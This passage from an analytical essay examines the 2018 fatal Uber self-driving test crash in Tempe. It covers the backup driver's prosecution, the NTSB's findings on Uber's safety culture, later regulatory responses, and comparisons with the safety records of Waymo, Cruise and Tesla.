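The Maricopa County Attorney's Office, which had once run a campaign against drunk driving with Uber, passed the case to Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part and returned the question of Vasquez's liability to Maricopa County. Michael Piccarreta, an Arizona defence lawyer who reviewed the case for Wired, said that Uber was "one step removed" from the crash and had a built-in defence because it had put a person in the car to prevent crashes. Green's claim in *Death By Uber 1* that Uber escaped all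 liability is true of criminal law, but the company paid settlements to Herzberg's family, the first of them ten days after the crash.

In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide, which carried four to eight years in prison. To convict her under Arizona law, prosecutors would have had to prove more than ordinary carelessness: a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would have taken in her position.

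Kratter and Morrison argued that the grand jury had compared her with the driver of an ordinary car, when it should have compared her with someone else monitoring an automated one. The research on reaction times supports that distinction. The second comparison still might not have cleared her, because common behavior among bored monitors is not necessarily reasonable. The NTSB's report also gives no gaze figures for Uber's other drivers, so it does not show whether looking down for a third of the trip was typical.

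Her lawyers were less careful with the NTSB's findings. They told the court that her conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns", because the finding about her attention was ninth on a list of 19. But the list follows the order of the report's analysis, not importance. Its second item, for example, is that the emergency services responded well.

The NTSB gives the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to "monitor the driving environment" and the automated driving system because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. It lists Uber ATG's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributes all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors are Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

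As Kratter and Morrison point out, "probable cause" in criminal law is the standard of evidence for bringing a charge, but the NTSB uses the phrase for its explanation of an accident, which is meant to prevent the next one. Green thinks most readers will take it as blame anyway. He suspects that investigators tend to pick the last person who could have prevented a crash, and notes that Herzberg and the software would also meet that test. The formal statement mentions the software's errors only indirectly, through Uber's risk assessment. It also attributes Vasquez's distraction to her personal phone. The NTSB adopted that wording in 2019, before her lawyers argued that she had been looking at her work phone.

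Their argument was never tested at trial. In February 2022 the court refused to send the case back to a grand jury. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, which means putting another person at risk rather than causing a death, and received three years' probation.

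## What the crash showed about safety culture

Vasquez's supervisors could have used the camera facing the driver's seat to check how she did her job. NTSB investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched footage of her before the crash. But Uber ATG had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on her professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

### The NTSB's case against Uber ATG

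Uber ATG employed more than 1,000 people in March 2018. According to the NTSB, it had no safety division and no manager dedicated to assessing the risk of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, did this along with his other duties. The company had a list of core values but no formal safety plan to assign responsibility for managing risk.

Uber applied its existing rules unevenly. Its policy called for drug tests before hiring, at random, on suspicion and after a crash, but Vasquez never took one, even though her supervisor reached the scene immediately after the crash. Using a phone at the wheel was a "critical" offence and the penalty was dismissal, but the ban was part of a longer booklet and drivers did not sign it separately.

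Managers seldom checked the driver videos, usually did so only after someone reported a problem, and could not document how often they looked. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule. They dismissed nine and, despite the stated penalty, retrained the other nine. Such infrequent checks could easily have missed others among Uber's drivers, who numbered 254 at the Tempe centre alone. By February 2018 managers had good reason to review the footage routinely, but they still did not.

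The video checks are the strongest part of the NTSB's case. If Vasquez's last trip was typical, a few minutes of almost any recording would have exposed the problem. The missing drug tests are weaker evidence, because the NTSB found no sign that drugs or fatigue had affected her. The NTSB treats the missing tests as evidence that Uber did not enforce its own rules.

### Layers of protection

The NTSB accepts that software under development will make mistakes. Their danger depends on whether something else catches them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and the driver misses one in ten of those mistakes. One hazard in 10,000 then ends in a crash. A separate braking system that prevents four out of five of those crashes would reduce the rate to one in 50,000.

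This multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, but people watch less closely when failures are rare. Suppose a car has no separate braking system, and its software improves until it mishandles only one hazard in 5,000. If the driver relaxes enough to miss half of those, one hazard in 10,000 still ends in a crash. A run of good results is therefore a poor reason to remove a layer.

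Uber ATG had switched off Volvo's automatic braking system, limited its own software's braking and removed the second person from the car, while hardly checking on the driver who remained. Each decision had its own technical or commercial reason, but nobody with a background in safety management was responsible for considering their combined effect on safety.

### Macrae's study

The NTSB mostly documented missing structures and unenforced rules. In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Macrae, a researcher at Nottingham University Business School, looked further into how the company worked. He analysed 48 documents (18 from the federal investigation, seven from Uber and 23 press reports) and sorted the sources of risk into five groups.

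| Source of risk | Meaning | Example at Uber ATG |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | A failure in one part spreads to others | New software could go onto public roads without passing a set of track tests |
| Organisational | The company is poorly equipped to catch errors | No system for managing safety |
| Technological | The machine has limits or flaws | The software lost an object's tracking history when its label changed |
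| Epistemic | The company does not know enough about how its system behaves | Several serious near misses went unreviewed for days |
| Cultural | Shared values and habits push towards risk | Leaders prized the number of miles driven |

According to press reports, one test car had driven onto a pavement, and another had nearly hit a car in the next lane. Uber ATG did not review such events for several days, until an experienced manager pursued them. In the month before the crash, a test car was damaged almost every other day. Employees had no authority to halt testing if they thought the cars were unsafe. A few days before Herzberg's death, a manager recommended, "do not drive the cars more than is necessary".

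Macrae concludes from this that a company should test no faster than it can learn from the results. Uber, for example, trained its drivers to expect jaywalking but did not use that knowledge in designing the software.

Macrae calls his framework provisional, since it rests on one crash and partly on contested reporting. It also doesn't compare Uber with other companies. They were counting miles too, so that habit alone cannot explain why Uber's car was the one that killed someone. Morris (2018) offers a partial comparison in *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*, reporting that Uber's cars had failed more often and more dramatically than competitors' for over a year.

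The available figures support the same conclusion, but they are not directly comparable. Press reports cited by Macrae put Uber's rate at one intervention every one to three miles in the three weeks before the crash, counting every intervention. Waymo's figure for 2016 was one per 5,000 miles. That figure probably involved some "cherry picking", as Lee told The Cognitive Revolution, because the company reviewed each takeover to judge whether it had mattered for safety. Still, different counting rules probably don't explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

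### Uber's reforms

Uber ATG commissioned an outside review and conducted its own. Before it resumed road testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. Uber ATG cut the longest stretch of driving without a break from four and a half hours to two, and had drivers sign the phone policy separately. Its records now showed regular drug testing.

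Uber also created a safety department, led by people with long experience in the field, and made the safety and training teams independent of the engineers developing the cars. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. A full safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks, would take until 2024.

The NTSB thought these organisational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but concluded only that they began to address the deficiencies. The new procedures restored missing layers of safety and answered several of Macrae's criticisms. The NTSB's caution was still reasonable, because Uber was using the procedures on a one-mile loop at low speed and had not yet tried them under the pressure of a large test programme with a launch date.

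### State and federal rules

Uber had chosen Arizona partly for its light regulation, according to Macrae, after California revoked the company's permission to test there. On 1 March 2018, seventeen days before the crash, Arizona's governor signed a new order on self-driving cars. A company testing with nobody inside had to state in writing that its cars met federal standards and could stop safely if the system failed, although the state had no process for checking. A company with a person in the car only had to obey the laws for ordinary vehicles, so Uber filed nothing. The order relied on the backup driver but did not require the company to explain how it would keep that driver attentive.

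Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash. When the NTSB published its report in late 2019, other companies could still test in the state just as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application to test, including a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive drivers, and have experts review the applications.

Pennsylvania had already moved in this direction with its July 2018 guidance, which officials said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced. The guidance called for a second person in the car at speeds above 25 mph, or extra training for a driver working alone. Permits were voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied for one. The state asked each for more information before approving its application, which suggests that regulators can apply some scrutiny without driving companies away.

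The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles, and the states regulate drivers. A test car fits this division badly because software and a person share the driving. NHTSA had listed 12 safety areas and invited companies to publish self-assessments, but it did not evaluate those assessments. Only 16 companies had submitted one by the time of the NTSB's report, while California alone had issued 62 testing permits.

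The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments mandatory and evaluate them continually, including how companies monitor their drivers. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, his Senate testimony as NTSB chairman, Sumwalt (2019) argued that this would also help states judge whether a company's approach to testing was adequate.

NHTSA declined in March 2020, writing that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such reports for safety and that the voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to advance transparency and safety (NHTSA, 2020). It said it would reconsider once there was more consensus.

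NHTSA had a point about the software, since there was no standard test of how well a self-driving car perceives the road. But a regulator does not need such a test to ask whether a company has a safety manager or checks its driver videos, and Uber ATG would have struggled to give good answers in 2018. The continuing evaluation was the more valuable half of the recommendation, because Uber already had written policies it did not follow, and a written report alone might have achieved little.

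By January 2026, Waymo had to report every serious incident involving its cars, and anyone could download the data, according to The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*. Crash reports let outsiders check a company's record, but only after harm has occurred. The NTSB had wanted someone to examine a company's precautions during testing, before a crash exposed their weaknesses.

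### Lee's later views

Lee has since discussed several of these problems, though the remarks below were about Waymo, Tesla and the industry in general, not Tempe. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he criticised the standard scale of driving automation, which runs up to level 5. At level 3, the car drives itself but hands control to a person when it has a problem. Lee called this "a safety nightmare", because someone who has not been paying attention may not know enough about the situation to make a safe decision.

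Lee prefers to divide cars by who is responsible for a crash. The driver is responsible in a car with driver assistance, such as a Tesla, however much of the work the car does, while the company is responsible in a driverless car. Uber's test car does not fit neatly into either group. Uber meant the system to become driverless, but during testing an employee had the duties of an ordinary driver and faced the criminal charge when the system failed.

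Lee's own rides show how quickly attention fades. He watched closely on his first Waymo trips, but by the fifth or sixth he was reading a book or looking at his phone because "nothing interesting is happening". This was harmless because Waymo passengers don't have to supervise the car. In a Tesla, where he did have to, he took over twice in about 45 minutes, once because the car was about to hit a plastic post beside a bike lane. A car that good is hard to supervise for months because its mistakes are too rare to hold a driver's attention, but it still makes enough of them to need a driver.

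He also described how slowly Waymo removed its safety drivers. Despite its early optimism, Waymo kept the drivers for about two years after launching its taxi service in 2018, and then ran only a small driverless service in 2020 and 2021. Lee was not sure why it took so long, but suspected that rare situations, such as fire scenes, were harder to handle than Waymo had expected.

These comments are specific in the way Lee asked the AI safety movement to be in his 2024 essay, because they are about who must pay attention and who is liable.

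### Later safety records

Waymo had driven 127 million miles by September 2025. According to statistics cited by The Argument, its cars had about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes per mile as human drivers and a fifth as many crashes in which an airbag deployed. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) rejects the confident conclusion that many people draw from such numbers.

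Zipper's doubt is justified for deaths. At the American average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, Waymo's mileage would produce about 1.6 deaths, so even a company no safer than average would have a one-in-five chance of recording none. Injuries and airbag deployments are much more common, and the difference in their rates is too large to dismiss as luck.

However, Waymo's own researchers did much of the analysis. Lee told The Argument that he saw no obvious gap in the crash data Waymo releases. He would find the comparisons more credible if outsiders made them, but "no one else has picked up the baton". His newsletter has reviewed the individual crashes instead. One review, quoted in Human Progress' *Human Drivers Are to Blame for Most Serious Waymo Collisions*, found that other vehicles were primarily responsible for most of the crashes, and possibly all, though erratic braking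 by Waymo may have contributed to a few rear-end crashes.

A reader commenting on The Argument's article pointed out that Waymo does not publish how often its cars need remote assistance. This makes its safety culture harder to judge, because near misses and interventions can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Uber's internal records were already alarming before March 2018, when one of its cars killed someone for the first time.

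Other companies have done worse. In 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, ran over a pedestrian after another car had hit her, and Cruise then misled regulators about it. Its driverless programme effectively ended as a result. Scientific American links Cruise's and Tesla's regulatory troubles to a Silicon Valley culture of "moving fast and breaking things".

Tech Brew's *The robotaxi trust problem* reports an estimate by the news site Electrek that Tesla's robotaxis crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as Tesla says human drivers do. The estimate is based on only about 14 crashes over 800,000 miles. A gap that large is probably not due to chance, but the count includes bumps at 1 or 2 mph, which human drivers may never report. The estimate is reason for concern about Tesla, but it is much weaker evidence than Waymo's record.

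### The cost of delay

Caution can also lead to deaths. Crashes killed 36,560 people on American roads in 2018, about 100 a day, and Sumwalt told the Senate that most such crashes involve human error. If driverless cars did 1 percent of the country's driving at half the usual death rate, each year of delay would mean about 180 more deaths. The Argument makes this case for Waymo, warning that many people will die if cities act on doubts that the data do not support.

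Philip Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that a better average safety record is not enough. *AV Safety Lessons To Be Learned from 2023 experiences* (2023) lists further conditions, including that the cars must not drive negligently or shift risk onto vulnerable people. A service could reduce total deaths by protecting its passengers while endangering more pedestrians. Waymo's estimate of 92 percent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, quoted in Human Progress' *Waymo’s Most Serious Crashes Are Rarely Waymo’s Fault*, suggests that it has not done so. Uber's test programme did put that risk on people outside the car, including Herzberg, who had no home address and had never agreed to take part.

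The argument that delaying self-driving cars leads to more deaths is strong for a service with Waymo's record, but much weaker for Uber in 2018, whose software was far from ready to replace human drivers. Testing that software might still have saved lives eventually by helping to produce a safer car. But reviewing driver videos and keeping a second person in each car would have slowed testing only a little, whereas the crash stopped Uber's road testing for nine months.
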